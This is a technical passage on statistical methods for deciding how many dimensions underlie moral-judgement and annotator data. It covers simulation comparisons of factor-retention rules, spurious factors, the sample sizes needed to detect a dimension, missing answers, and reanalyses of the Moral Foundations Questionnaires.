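Moral questionnaires often measure several related attitudes with a handful of items each. The closest match to that layout is a condition in *A Comparison of Ten Methods for Determining the Number of Factors* (Pearson, Mundfrom and Piccone, 2013) with 200 people, four items per dimension, correlations of 0.4 between dimensions, and loadings that vary between 0.3 and 0.9. Each entry below is the average number of dimensions kept over 1,000 samples, calculated from the paper's reported mean errors.

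| Rule | 2 true dimensions | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's rule | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| AIC | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Parallel analysis, common-factor | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Chi-square test | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Parallel analysis, component | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| BIC | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Component parallel analysis levels off at about three dimensions, so if it finds three in a questionnaire like this, the population could have four, five or six. BIC does worse, keeping fewer dimensions when there are six than when there are two. Each added dimension brings four more items, so the penalty per dimension rises while the separate dimensions stay weak.

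The average number of dimensions AIC retains is close to the true number, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Across all conditions with correlated or uncorrelated dimensions, AIC chose the right number in 87 per cent of samples and kept one too many in 11 per cent. Pearson and colleagues suggest examining both the model that AIC selects and the next smaller one.

Parallel analysis is much more accurate with more items per dimension. With six true dimensions and the same correlations, the component version keeps an average of 3.1 dimensions with four items each, 5.7 with eight and 6.0 with twelve. Kaiser's rule gets worse as the questionnaire grows, keeping 7.7, 14.1 and then 21.2 dimensions. With four items each, removing the correlations raises the component version's average from 3.1 to 5.9.

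Pearson and colleagues recommend the common-factor version of parallel analysis, while Lim and Jahng recommend the component version. Minor dimensions probably explain most of this difference. The simulation behind the table has no minor dimensions, and Lim and Jahng also found the common-factor version more accurate when there were none.

Results for the chi-square test also differ between studies. At the 5 per cent level, the test should accept an unnecessary dimension in about one sample in twenty. Pearson and colleagues observed roughly that rate in most conditions, but Caron found an error rate of about 20 per cent in easy scenarios. Pearson and colleagues used Bartlett's correction, an adjustment to the test statistic, which may account for part of the gap.

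### Learning a rule from simulated data

Researchers can train a machine-learning model to predict the number of dimensions instead of designing a rule. Goretzko (2020) included this approach in a doctoral thesis. In *Factor Retention Using Machine Learning With Ordinal Data*, Goretzko and Bühner (2022) tested the resulting rule, the Factor Forest, on questionnaire answers.

The training data are simulated datasets with one to eight dimensions, 4 to 80 items and 200 to 1,000 people. The researchers describe each dataset by 184 features, including its eigenvalues, its sample size and the numbers of dimensions that three other rules return. They train a sequence of small decision trees to predict the true number of dimensions from these features, and each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. To use the rule, an analyst calculates the same features for a real dataset and enters them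 into the trained model.

The Factor Forest found the right number of dimensions in 85 per cent of the 760,000 new test datasets, and parallel analysis did so in 77 per cent. The datasets had one, four or six dimensions, with four or seven items per dimension and correlations of 0 or 0.3. Items had between two and six possible answers, and the answers were skewed in half of the conditions.

| Rule | Two answers | Six answers | Two answers, skewed | Six answers, skewed | Usual error |
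|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor Forest | 80% | 93% | 74% | 85% | Almost none on average |
| Parallel analysis | 73% | 84% | 65% | 77% | Too few |
| Comparison data | 55% | 75% | 52% | 70% | Too few |
| Empirical Kaiser criterion | 65% | 65% | 63% | 65% | Too few |
| Kaiser's rule | 43% | 61% | 39% | 55% | Too many |

Most of the improvement comes from offering three possible answers instead of two. For parallel analysis with unskewed answers, accuracy is 73 per cent with two possible answers, 80 per cent with three and 84 per cent with six. A researcher who can choose the answer format therefore gains a good deal by avoiding yes-or-no questions.

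The comparison favours the Factor Forest in one respect, because the test datasets resembled its training data except that their answers were ordered rather than normally distributed. Real data can differ from both the training and test data in the same ways. The main test had no minor dimensions and no negative loadings or correlations. The Factor Forest also can't return zero dimensions, because none of its training datasets had zero.

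Goretzko and Bühner used the common-factor version of parallel analysis, which did relatively badly when there was only one dimension. In Lim and Jahng's simulations of a single dimension with continuous answers, that version was right in 79 per cent of samples, compared with 94 per cent for the component version at the same percentile.

Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error on held-out data has also done well in simulations. In *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2024), it slightly outperformed existing methods, including parallel analysis. Other researchers use fit indices, which measure how closely a model reproduces the observed correlations. They add dimensions until the index improves by less than a chosen amount. Finch (2019) examines this approach in *Using Fit Statistic Differences to Determine the Optimal Number of Factors* and notes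 that no existing tool is best in every application. *Comparing Accuracy of Parallel Analysis and Fit Statistics* compares it with parallel analysis for ordered answers, where earlier simulations had given conflicting results.

None of these simulations reproduces every feature of moral judgement data. Those by Pearson and colleagues have similar correlated dimensions with few items, but a different answer format. Those by Lim and Jahng include ordered answers, skew, minor dimensions and strong correlations, with four, six or eight items per dimension. With four ordered answers and correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, their most accurate version of parallel analysis found the right number of dimensions in 44 per cent of samples.

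### False dimensions from unequal agreement rates

In the simulations, a dimension counts as correct if the researcher built it into the data. In real data, a rule can correctly detect a pattern that has nothing to do with values. Such a pattern produces real correlations between items, so adding annotators only makes it easier to detect, and the analyst has to find another way to recognise that it is unrelated to values.

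Difficulty factors are one example. Suppose 30 yes-or-no items all measure the same attitude, and the opinions behind any two items correlate at 0.5. Ninety per cent of annotators agree with each of the first 15 items, and 10 per cent agree with each of the others. If the underlying opinions are normally distributed, the ordinary correlation between the answers to two items is about 0.25 when the items have the same agreement rate and about 0.10 when their rates differ.

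The correlation matrix for the whole population then has eigenvalues of 6.0 and 2.9, followed by 28 of 0.75. The second dimension has a strength of 3.9 relative to the remaining eigenvalues, well above the 2.5 of the second dimension in the running example. It would pass any of the usual rules, even though it only separates popular statements from unpopular ones.

To check for a difficulty factor, the analyst plots each item's loading on the suspect dimension against the share of annotators who agreed with that item. If the loadings follow the agreement rates, the analyst repeats the analysis with polychoric correlations, or with a logistic model that has a separate average for each item. In this example, every polychoric correlation is 0.5 and the second dimension disappears. A dimension that remains may still reflect values, even if popular and unpopular items lie at opposite ends of it.

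Polychoric correlations don't remove every effect of skew. Lim and Jahng applied them to items with four answer options, half skewed in one direction and half in the other. As the skew increased from none to its highest level, the accuracy of component parallel analysis with the average threshold fell from 61 to 43 per cent. It missed more of the real dimensions but did not, on average, add false ones. The common-factor version kept more dimensions as the skew increased.

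### Acquiescence

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Because it affects every item, even a small amount can create a strong dimension. If it accounts for 5 per cent of the variance of each of 30 otherwise unrelated items, every pair of items correlates at 0.05. The largest eigenvalue is then 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45 and the others are 0.95, which gives a signal strength of 2.6, slightly more than that of the second dimension in the running example.

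If agreeing with each statement in a questionnaire indicates the same value, such as respect for authority, the data can't separate people who hold that value from people who tend to agree. The questionnaire needs opposing statements, such as "Children should obey their parents" and "Children should question their parents". Someone with a strong view agrees with one and disagrees with the other, while an acquiescent person agrees with both.

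For the diagnostic, the analyst averages each annotator's answers over these opposing pairs, before any reverse scoring. Real attitudes largely cancel out in this average, but acquiescence remains. If annotators' positions on a dimension correlate strongly with their averages, the dimension mainly reflects acquiescence. The analyst can then subtract each annotator's average from their original answers and factorise again. Without opposing statements, this subtraction would also remove part of the annotator's real attitude.

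Annotators choosing between two AI responses have no "agree" option, but they may favour whichever response they see first. Randomising the order lets the analyst test for this by checking whether a dimension predicts how often an annotator chooses the first response.

### Near-duplicate items

When two items have almost the same wording, their answers also correlate for reasons other than the value they measure. An annotator may interpret an unusual word the same way both times, or repeat their first answer to be consistent. If the noise on two items in the running example had correlation c, it would create an extra dimension with a signal strength of about 1 + c. Exact duplicates have c = 1, which gives the strength of 2 that earlier made it misleading to hold out only one of the pair.

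With 200 annotators, the detection threshold is 1.39. A pair of items with correlation c has a strength of 1 + c, so it becomes detectable when c is above 0.39. Larger groups of similar items are detectable at much lower correlations. Three items have a strength of 1 + 2c, so a correlation of 0.20 is enough.

A dimension that loads heavily on two or three items and hardly at all on the others is a sign of duplicate items. The analyst can compare these items, then keep only one or average them, and repeat the analysis. If the dimension came only from the wording, it will disappear.

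This test can't show whether a dimension that only two items measure is a real value or an effect of their wording, because removing one of the items would make a real value disappear too. Writing new items about the same value, with different wording and situations, solves this problem. A real value should also affect answers to the new items, while a wording effect should be limited to the original two.

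### A curved second dimension

Principal component analysis and factor analysis assume that an annotator's answer to an item keeps rising or keeps falling as their position on a dimension increases. This assumption fails when people prefer a middle option and dislike the options on both sides of it.

Suppose five annotators rate five punishments for burning the national flag: none, a small fine, a large fine, a month in prison and a year in prison. Each annotator prefers a different punishment and gives it 4 points. They take off one point for every step away from it, so the person who prefers a large fine rates the five options 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2. The annotators differ only in how severe they want the punishment to be.

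In a principal component analysis with the item averages subtracted, the first dimension accounts for 83 per cent of the disagreement and the second for 15 per cent.

| Preferred punishment | Position on dimension 1 | Position on dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| Small fine | −1.9 | 0.5 |
| Large fine | 0 | 1.3 |
| Month in prison | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Year in prison | 3.1 | −1.2 |

The first dimension orders the annotators by severity. The second separates moderates from people at either extreme. Each annotator's position on the second follows from their position on the first, though an analyst might interpret the second as a taste for compromise. Principal components are uncorrelated, which rules out a straight-line relation between them but not a curved one.

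Plotting positions on the second dimension against positions on the first shows the curve as an arch. The analyst can also correlate the second-dimension positions with the squares of the first-dimension positions. Here the correlation is −0.996, so the second dimension adds almost no information to the first. With real annotators, noise would weaken the correlation. The analyst should then fit an unfolding model, in which ratings depend on the distance between a person and an item, and test whether a second dimension still improves held-out predictions.

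## How many annotators, and how many answers from each, does a dimension need?

A dimension can be real and free of wording effects, yet too weak to detect in the data. In the running example, 200 annotators are too few to reveal the third dimension. The number needed depends on the strength of the dimension, the number of items, the retention rule and how many items each annotator judges.

### The detection threshold

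When the noise variance is 1, the noise edge is (1 + √g)² and the detection threshold is 1 + √g, where g is the number of items divided by the number of annotators. The mathematicians Marchenko and Pastur derived the noise edge for large tables of pure noise.

Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, added a few real dimensions to this noise. If a dimension has a signal strength s above 1 + √g, its sample eigenvalue is close to

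s + g × s ÷ (s − 1)

The second term is the inflation from fitting the axis to chance patterns as well as real ones. When s is 1 + √g, the whole expression equals the noise edge. Any weaker dimension also gives an eigenvalue at the noise edge, where the largest eigenvalue would be without it.

Statisticians call this change the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who first proved it for complex-valued data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates it with 500 variables and 1,000 observations, for which the threshold is 1.71. A dimension of strength 2.5 should have an eigenvalue of about 3.3, above the noise edge of 2.9, while one of strength 1.5 should produce no separate eigenvalue.

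The formula is exact only for infinitely large tables, but it works well for much smaller ones. Baik and Silverstein simulated 200 observations of 100 variables with dimensions of strength 4 and 3. The formula predicts eigenvalues of 4.67 and 3.75, and they observed 4.66 and 3.55. They observed 4.71 and 3.62 with data built from variables that could only be −1 or 1, so the result doesn't require normally distributed data.

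Rearranging the threshold gives the number of annotators a dimension needs:

annotators > items ÷ (signal strength − 1)²

For the idealised running example, with 30 items, normally distributed data and dimensions of strength 6, 2.5 and 1.3, the results are as follows.

| Annotators | Threshold | Detectable dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.73 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.77 | 2 |
| 200 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.17 | 3 |

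The second dimension needs 14 annotators and the third needs 334. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the variance a dimension adds to the noise, so a dimension that adds half as much variance needs four times as many annotators.

In real samples, the chance of detecting a dimension rises gradually with the number of annotators. A test that accepts a false dimension in one sample in twenty would find the third dimension in about a third of samples of 500 annotators, three quarters of samples of 1,000 and nearly all samples of 2,000.

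### Finding a dimension before its loadings are accurate

An analyst can detect a dimension long before the data show which items belong to it. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for how closely the fitted axis matches the true one. The squared correlation between their loadings is approximately

(1 − g ÷ (s − 1)²) ÷ (1 + g ÷ (s − 1))

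It is 0 at the detection threshold and approaches 1 as the number of annotators grows. In the idealised running example, 200 annotators give 0.97 for the first dimension and 0.85 for the second. For the third, 1,000 annotators give only 0.61, and reaching 0.9 takes about 4,200 annotators.

A study with 1,000 annotators could therefore report the correct number of dimensions and still misdescribe the third. Researchers name a dimension after the items with the largest loadings, so two such studies might use different names for the third dimension.

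### Annotators needed under each rule

Information criteria and held-out likelihood require more data to retain a dimension than is needed to detect it. The table compares them in the idealised running example. The rough figures allow one unit of deviance per parameter for fitting noise. The refined figures use the sample eigenvalue and, for held-out likelihood, the accuracy of the fitted axis.

| Rule | Second dimension, rough | Third dimension, rough | Third dimension, refined |
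|---|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold | 14 | 334 | 334 |
| AIC | 50 | 750 | 600 |
| Held-out likelihood | 50 | 750 | 1,050 |
| BIC | 220 | 5,700 | 5,600 |

The refined AIC figure comes from the exact large-sample condition in *High dimensional PCA*. If e is the dimension's sample eigenvalue, AIC keeps the dimension when

e − 1 − ln e > 2g

The left side is the fall in deviance per annotator, and the right side is the penalty per annotator. For the third dimension, the two are nearly equal between 350 and 600 annotators. The total fall in deviance is about 55 at 350 annotators and 60 at 600, while the total penalty is 56 to 60, depending on how the analyst counts parameters. The fall in deviance differs by about 10 from one sample to another, so in this range chance largely decides whether AIC keeps the third dimension.

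*High dimensional PCA* also proposes smaller penalties that lower AIC's requirement to the detection threshold. With these penalties, the probability of choosing the right number of dimensions still approaches 1 as the table grows, but the stricter form of consistency no longer holds.

Held-out likelihood requires more annotators than AIC to support keeping a dimension, because the fitted axis is still inaccurate in smaller samples. With 750 annotators, adding the third dimension fits the original sample better but makes predictions for new people slightly worse.

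Horn's parallel analysis needs far more annotators than any of these rules to detect the third dimension. As the sample grows, the eigenvalues of shuffled correlations approach 1, so parallel analysis turns into Kaiser's rule, which keeps dimensions with eigenvalues above 1. The third dimension has a population eigenvalue of 1.3, but dividing by the average item variance of 1.23 gives only 1.06 on the correlation scale. If all items have the same variance, parallel analysis's threshold for the third dimension falls below 1.06 at about 15,000 annotators. A dimension of strength 1.2 would have a correlation eigenvalue below 1, and parallel analysis would miss it however many people answered.

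This is a weakness of short questionnaires with many annotators, a case Dobriban excludes from his proof. Revised parallel analysis and deflation avoid most of the problem.

### Why the number grows in very large samples

With a fixed questionnaire, adding annotators lowers the detection threshold towards 1. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes that every dimension ends up above the threshold as the ratio of items to annotators goes to zero. With 30 items and 100,000 annotators, the threshold is 1.02, and a dimension at that level accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance.

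In a sample this large, even trivial patterns pass a significance test. Two items with similar wording produce a detectable dimension if their noise correlates at 0.02, whereas with 200 annotators the correlation would have to reach 0.39. Small effects of question order or translation can produce dimensions in the same way.

The number may never settle if the population has no clear last dimension. Consider another idealised population with 30 items, in which the first dimension adds 5 units of variance to the noise, the second 2.5, the third 1.25, and so on, each half the one before. An ideal eigenvalue test would find these numbers:

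| Annotators | Detectable dimensions |
|---|---|
| 200 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 9 |

Each fourfold increase in annotators adds about one dimension. None of the four numbers is an error, and finding nine dimensions instead of four does not show that people are more complicated.

Parallel analysis also finds more factors in larger samples for a 25-item personality questionnaire designed to measure five traits. According to the manual for a common parallel analysis program, on RDocumentation, samples of 200 or fewer give five factors and samples of 1,000 or more give six. The manual calls this sensitivity to sample size "a sad observation about parallel analysis".

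The analyst can keep the number of dimensions from growing with the number of annotators by setting a minimum signal strength before looking at the results. With a minimum of 1.25, for example, the halving population has five dimensions whether 1,000 or 100,000 people answer. The minimum also determines how large the study has to be, since detecting a strength of 1.25 with 30 items takes at least 480 annotators.

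The minimum should apply to the estimated signal strength, because sample eigenvalues are inflated. With 1,000 annotators, a dimension of strength 1.25 has a sample eigenvalue of about 1.40. Keeping every sample eigenvalue above 1.25 would also retain some noise, since noise alone produces eigenvalues up to about 1.38.

### More people or more answers from each

A researcher with money for more answers can recruit more annotators, write more items or repeat existing ones. The third dimension of the idealised running example adds 0.3 units of variance across 30 items, or 0.01 per item. The table shows how many annotators this dimension needs under different designs.

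| Design | Signal strength | Annotators needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 30 items | 1.3 | 334 | 10,000 |
| 30 more items that load equally on the dimension | 1.6 | 167 | 10,000 |
| 30 more items unrelated to the dimension | 1.3 | 667 | 40,000 |
| Original items asked twice, all noise is inconsistency | 1.6 | 84 | 5,000 |
| Original items asked twice, half the noise is inconsistency | 1.4 | 188 | 11,300 |

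Doubling the number of items halves the number of annotators needed if the new items load equally on the dimension, so the total number of answers stays the same. Adding unrelated items makes the dimension harder to find. Nadakuditi and Edelman likewise point out that adding sensors raises the detection threshold. A broad questionnaire can therefore miss a narrow disagreement that a shorter one would detect.

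Averaging a person's two answers to the same item reduces noise from inconsistency, but not noise from lasting opinions about single cases. In this example, asking each person twice takes fewer answers than recruiting more people when inconsistency makes up more than about 60 per cent of the noise. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer.

Adding annotators also does little to help locate any one person on a dimension. Even if the loadings were known exactly, the squared correlation between estimated and true positions would be (s − 1) ÷ s. In the running example this is 83 per cent for the first dimension, 60 per cent for the second and 23 per cent for the third. Only more answers from the same person can raise these figures. But more annotators are essential for describing a varied population, including any dimension that separates a small minority from everyone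 else.

### When each annotator judges only some items

Few people will judge hundreds of AI responses or moral cases, so large studies often give each annotator a small share of the items. The analyst can estimate the correlation between two items only from people who judged both, so the number of people who judged each pair matters more than the number of people in the study.

If there are p items and each of n annotators judges k of them at random, the average number of people per pair is

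n × k(k − 1) ÷ (p(p − 1))

With 1,000 annotators who each judge 20 items, a pool of 50 items gives 155 people per pair. A pool of 500 gives 1.5.

When annotators far outnumber items and the gaps are random, the number of annotators in the detection threshold can be roughly replaced by the number of people who answered both items in a pair. This approximation is slightly optimistic, because gaps also turn some of the variance from strong dimensions into noise. The next table shows three ways to spread 6,000 answers over the 30 items of the running example.

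| Design | People per pair | Weakest detectable strength |
|---|---|---|
| 200 annotators, 30 items each | 200 | 1.39 |
| 600 annotators, 10 items each | 62 | 1.70 |
| 2,000 annotators, 3 items each | 14 | 2.47 |

The third design has ten times as many annotators as the first but can barely detect the second dimension, whose strength is 2.5. Doubling the number of items each annotator judges roughly quadruples the number of people who judge both items in a given pair, while doubling the number of annotators only doubles it. A fixed budget is therefore better at finding dimensions when it buys more answers from fewer people, until tired annotators start to answer carelessly.

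Even when every item has many answers, the sets of people who judge different items need to overlap. If half of the annotators judge only items 1 to 15 and the other half judge only items 16 to 30, the data contain no information about how the two sets of items correlate. A model with one attitude behind all 30 items would fit as well as a model with two unrelated attitudes, one behind each set. Adding annotators under the same design would not help. The researcher can instead give everyone a few common items, or draw each person's items at random from the full list.

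When annotators choose which items to judge, many pairs of items can have no annotator in common even if the average number of shared annotators per pair looks adequate. The smallest overlaps are worth checking as well as the average.

### Comparison data with the same gaps

Parallel analysis on an incomplete table needs comparison data with the same gaps. Suppose 1,000 annotators each judge 10 of 30 items, and their answers contain no real dimensions of disagreement. About 103 annotators judge both items in any given pair, so the largest eigenvalue of the estimated correlations should be about 2.1. In complete comparison data for 1,000 annotators, the largest eigenvalue expected from noise is only 1.38. About eight of the incomplete table's 30 noise eigenvalues would exceed that value, and comparing the two sets rank by rank would retain about half of the 30.

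R Documentation's *fa.parallel* describes software that uses both random normal data and shuffled answers. Either can work for incomplete tables if the gaps stay in place. To keep them in place when shuffling, the analyst exchanges answers to an item only among the people who judged it. If the shuffle moves the gaps too, each item keeps its number of answers, but the number of people who judged both items in a pair changes. In the design with two separate sets, for example, moving the gaps would create overlap between items that no annotator judged together.

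### What simulations with missing answers found

Goretzko (2021), in *Factor Retention in Exploratory Factor Analysis With Missing Data*, tested four retention rules on simulated questionnaires with 10 or 25 per cent of answers missing. Each had two, four or six dimensions, 16 to 48 items and 250, 500 or 1,000 respondents. Loadings were between 0.5 and 0.7, so most rules would easily find the right number of dimensions in complete data.

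Pairwise deletion, the simplest treatment of missing answers, calculates each correlation from the people who answered both items. The other treatments use imputation, which fills each gap with a plausible value. Predictive mean matching copies an answer from a person with a similar predicted answer, while random forest imputation predicts the answer with many decision trees. Goretzko filled each table five times and used the number of dimensions that came up most often.

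| Rule | Pairwise deletion | Predictive mean matching | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis, common-factor | 98% | 91% | 99% |
| Factor Forest | 97% | 91% | 98% |
| Parallel analysis, component | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| Comparison data | 66% | 55% | 96% |

For parallel analysis, pairwise deletion did about as well as more elaborate treatments of missing data. The comparison data method's results depended heavily on the treatment. Goretzko suggests this is because the method reproduces the distribution of answers to each item, which poor imputation can distort.

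Accuracy in small samples can fall far below these averages. With 250 people, 48 items and a quarter of the answers missing, the Factor Forest was right in 99 per cent of samples after random forest imputation but only 39 per cent after predictive mean matching. Accuracy was almost the same whether answers were missing entirely at random or their absence depended on other observed answers, except when the comparison data method was used with pairwise deletion.

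These results are weak evidence about very sparse tables. If gaps are independent, 56 per cent of people will have answered both questions in a typical pair when a quarter of the answers are missing, but only 1 per cent will have when 90 per cent are missing. Goretzko considered gaps above 25 per cent rare in single questionnaires, but called for research on much higher rates because newer ways of collecting data can produce them. Earlier simulations with weaker loadings or only 60 to 120 people found pairwise deletion worse than imputation, so its good performance here may depend on the easy conditions.

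### Subsampling curves

An analyst with a large dataset can measure how the number of dimensions depends on the number of annotators:

1. Choose several sample sizes, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800.
2. At each size, draw many random groups of annotators, keeping all of each person's answers.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each group, including the item averages and any comparison data.
4. Plot the average number of dimensions against the number of annotators, together with the spread at each size.

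No group should contain more than about half of the annotators, because larger groups share so many people that they agree almost automatically.

The spread matters because an average of 2.5 could mean that half the groups gave two dimensions and half gave three. *Improving the Use of Parallel Analysis by Accounting for Sampling Variability* (2025) recommends reporting the proportion of random samples that suggest each number, especially when samples are small. Subsampling also helps to test the rules. In *What can the Real World do for simulation studies*, Bollmann, Heene and colleagues (2015) treated factor analyses of large real datasets as the truth and drew subsamples of different sizes from those datasets.

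In *Sample Size for Parallel Analysis and Not-So-Common Criteria*, Ruengvirayudh and Brooks (2022) drew samples from the exam results of about 400,000 Thai school students. One of their tests had nine mathematics questions chosen to measure a single dimension. The table gives the average number of dimensions found in 1,500 samples of each size.

| Rule | 100 people | 400 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
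| Parallel analysis, component, 95th percentile | 1.14 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Parallel analysis, component, average | 1.42 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Parallel analysis, common-factor, 95th percentile | 1.76 | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| Parallel analysis, common-factor, average | 3.04 | 2.20 | 2.06 |
| Kaiser's rule | 2.79 | 1.73 | 1.19 |
| Eigenvalues above 0.7 | 5.19 | 5.84 | 6.20 |

All six curves come from the same answers. Component parallel analysis levels off at one dimension, but the common-factor version with the average threshold levels off near two. The number retained by Kaiser's rule falls because larger samples leave fewer noise eigenvalues above 1. With a cut-off of 0.7, the number keeps rising, although the questions were chosen to measure one thing. A plateau therefore shows that a rule gives stable results, but those results may still be wrong.

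Based on six exam datasets, Ruengvirayudh and Brooks recommend 200 people as an absolute minimum for consistent results, 300 as acceptable and 400 as desirable. They also found that 100 random comparison datasets gave nearly the same results as 1,000. Their tests had 9 to 40 right-or-wrong questions, and the structures they chose had one or two dimensions with fairly strong loadings, so the advice doesn't carry over to weak dimensions. In the idealised running example, 400 annotators would be barely enough to detect the third dimension and far too few to estimate its loadings.

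A plateau rules out only dimensions that would have become detectable within the range of the curve. With 30 items, an ideal test that finds two dimensions at both 50 and 200 annotators suggests there is no third with a strength between 1.39 and 1.77. The running example has this plateau, and its third dimension has a strength just below 1.39. With parallel analysis, the same plateau would continue to about 15,000 annotators.

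If the curve is still rising at the largest sample size, the analyst should look at the dimensions that appear last. Dimensions that load on two or three similar items point to wording effects. If they load on many items but keep getting weaker, the population may have no clear last dimension, and the analyst needs to set a minimum dimension size to get a stable count. A late dimension that exceeds this minimum and has the same loadings in separate groups of annotators is probably one that smaller samples missed.

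To plot a second curve, showing the number of dimensions against answers per person, the analyst keeps all annotators and hides a growing share of their answers at random. If this curve is still rising when no answers are hidden, while the curve for annotators is flat, asking each annotator more questions may reveal more dimensions than recruiting more annotators. The exam and the personality questionnaire show how such curves behave, but neither measures values, so they can't show where a curve for moral disagreement would level off.

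## How firm are the reported numbers of moral foundations?

Moral psychology is a good test case for how much a published count of dimensions depends on the items, the annotators and the retention rule. Its best-known count comes from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 after reviewing research in evolutionary psychology and anthropology. According to the theory, all cultures build their moralities on the same five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Later studies have reported two, three, six and seven dimensions.

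### Five foundations, chosen before the data

The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 30 items, six for each foundation. Half ask how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was cruel, is to the annotator's moral judgements. The other half ask whether the annotator agrees with a statement, such as "I am proud of my country's history". Graham and colleagues wrote the items to measure five foundations, so the number did not come from a retention rule. In 2011 they tested the design on the answers of 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries.

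They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst decides beforehand which items load on which dimension and then checks how well the model reproduces the correlations. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, recount that Graham and colleagues compared models with one to six dimensions, and that five correlated dimensions fitted best. Whether they fitted well depends on the index. The comparative fit index (CFI) sets the model against a baseline in which no items correlate:

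CFI = 1 − (model's χ² − its degrees of freedom) ÷ (baseline's χ² − its degrees of freedom)

Here χ² measures how far a model's correlations are from the observed ones, and the degrees of freedom are the value χ² would have on average if the model were correct. The five-dimensional model had a CFI of 0.824, so it removed 82 per cent of the baseline's excess misfit, which is below the usual minimum of 0.95. Another common index, RMSEA, measures misfit per degree of freedom and per person. It was 0.046, below the usual maximum of 0.06. The two indices can disagree when items correlate weakly, because the baseline then has little misfit and even small errors in the tested model are a large share of it.

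Five was therefore the best of the numbers tried, but the model left much of the correlation between items unexplained. Iurino and Saucier analysed a 20-item version with 8,055 people in 27 countries and also found support for five dimensions, but these did not match the theory's five foundations because the items loaded on them differently from the way the theory predicts.

Other reanalyses found fewer dimensions. The theory groups care and fairness as "individualising" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Harper and Rhodes (2021) studied 750 people in two British samples and proposed two dimensions similar to these groups, compassion and traditionalism. Adding nine items about liberty raised the count to three, because a model with liberty as a third dimension then did better.

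*A Validation Study of the Extended Relevance Scale using the D3mirt Package* also reports three dimensions, but different ones: compassion, conformity and collectivism. The collectivism items also depended on the other two dimensions. The study used the 15 relevance items and two new ones, about hurting one's group and abandoning one's team, with American samples of 1,560 and 1,380 people. The rule for the exploratory analysis was to add dimensions until the typical leftover correlation between items was no more than 0.05. The main analysis used software that handles only three-dimensional models, so it could not have produced a fourth dimension.

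### Six foundations in the second questionnaire

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced a second questionnaire, the MFQ-2. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The MFQ-2 replaces fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. Equality concerns equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality concerns rewards that match merit or contribution.

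Atari and colleagues argue for six foundations mainly on theoretical grounds. The theory has five criteria for a foundation: people apply it when judging how others treat third parties, they react to violations quickly and emotionally, the concern appears in many cultures, there is evidence that humans are born prepared to acquire it, and it has an evolutionary explanation. Atari and colleagues argue that equality and proportionality each meet these criteria, citing studies of young children, other primates and many cultures. The criteria can justify a list of foundations, but they don't show when it is complete. The theory's founders acknowledged this in 2013, writing of the number of foundations, "There may be 74, or perhaps 122, or 27, or maybe only five".

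The team began by collecting answers to 116 statements from 840 people in the United States and India. They analysed each foundation's statements separately, fixed the number of dimensions at one, and dropped statements that loaded weakly. This left 90 statements for a second sample of 971 people: 491 in the United States, 380 in India and 100 in Iran. After more deletions, the team factorised the remaining 73 statements together.

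In the supplement, Atari and colleagues report that parallel analysis suggested between five and seven factors, depending on the specification. They used the theory to choose six from this range.

The earlier analyses had also made a result of one dimension per foundation more likely. If the loyalty statements measured both loyalty to country and loyalty to family, an analysis with one dimension could not separate the two. It would favour the statements that fit a single dimension and drop the rest.

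The data support six dimensions in this solution, but the dimensions also differ somewhat from the six foundations. The loyalty dimension is patriotism, since the seven statements that load most strongly on it are all about one's country, such as feeling angry when someone insults it. Another dimension combines authority with family. Three of the four statements about loyalty to family load most strongly on it, together with obedience to parents, learning from elders and respect for tradition.

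Differences between countries may have contributed to this pattern, because the team analysed the three samples together. The statement about insults to one's country averaged 2.48 out of 5 in the United States and 4.12 in India. That gap accounts for 29 per cent of the statement's variance across those two samples, compared with 3 per cent for a statement about empathy with people who have suffered. Subtracting one overall average per item leaves such gaps in the data, and a retention rule can then treat them as disagreement between individuals. The World Values Survey analysis described earlier factorised national averages on purpose, but this pooled sample mixes differences between countries with differences between individuals. Subtracting each country's averages first, or running parallel analysis within each country, would separate them.

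### How well the six foundations held up

The team later gave 50 candidate statements to 3,902 people in 19 other populations. They fitted a six-dimension model, removed 14 statements that loaded on more than one dimension, and refitted the model to the same answers. The CFI rose from 0.958 to 0.979. This test favours the six-dimension model, because the team had used the same answers to remove the statements that fitted it least well. A stricter model, in which each statement could load only on its own foundation, had a CFI of 0.896 across the 19 populations.

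Four of the final 36 statements load more strongly on the authority dimension than on their own. One of them, about the loyalty of a sports team's members, loads at 0.36 on authority and 0.10 on loyalty. The loyalty dimension again depends mainly on three statements about one's country, with loadings of 0.70 to 0.83.

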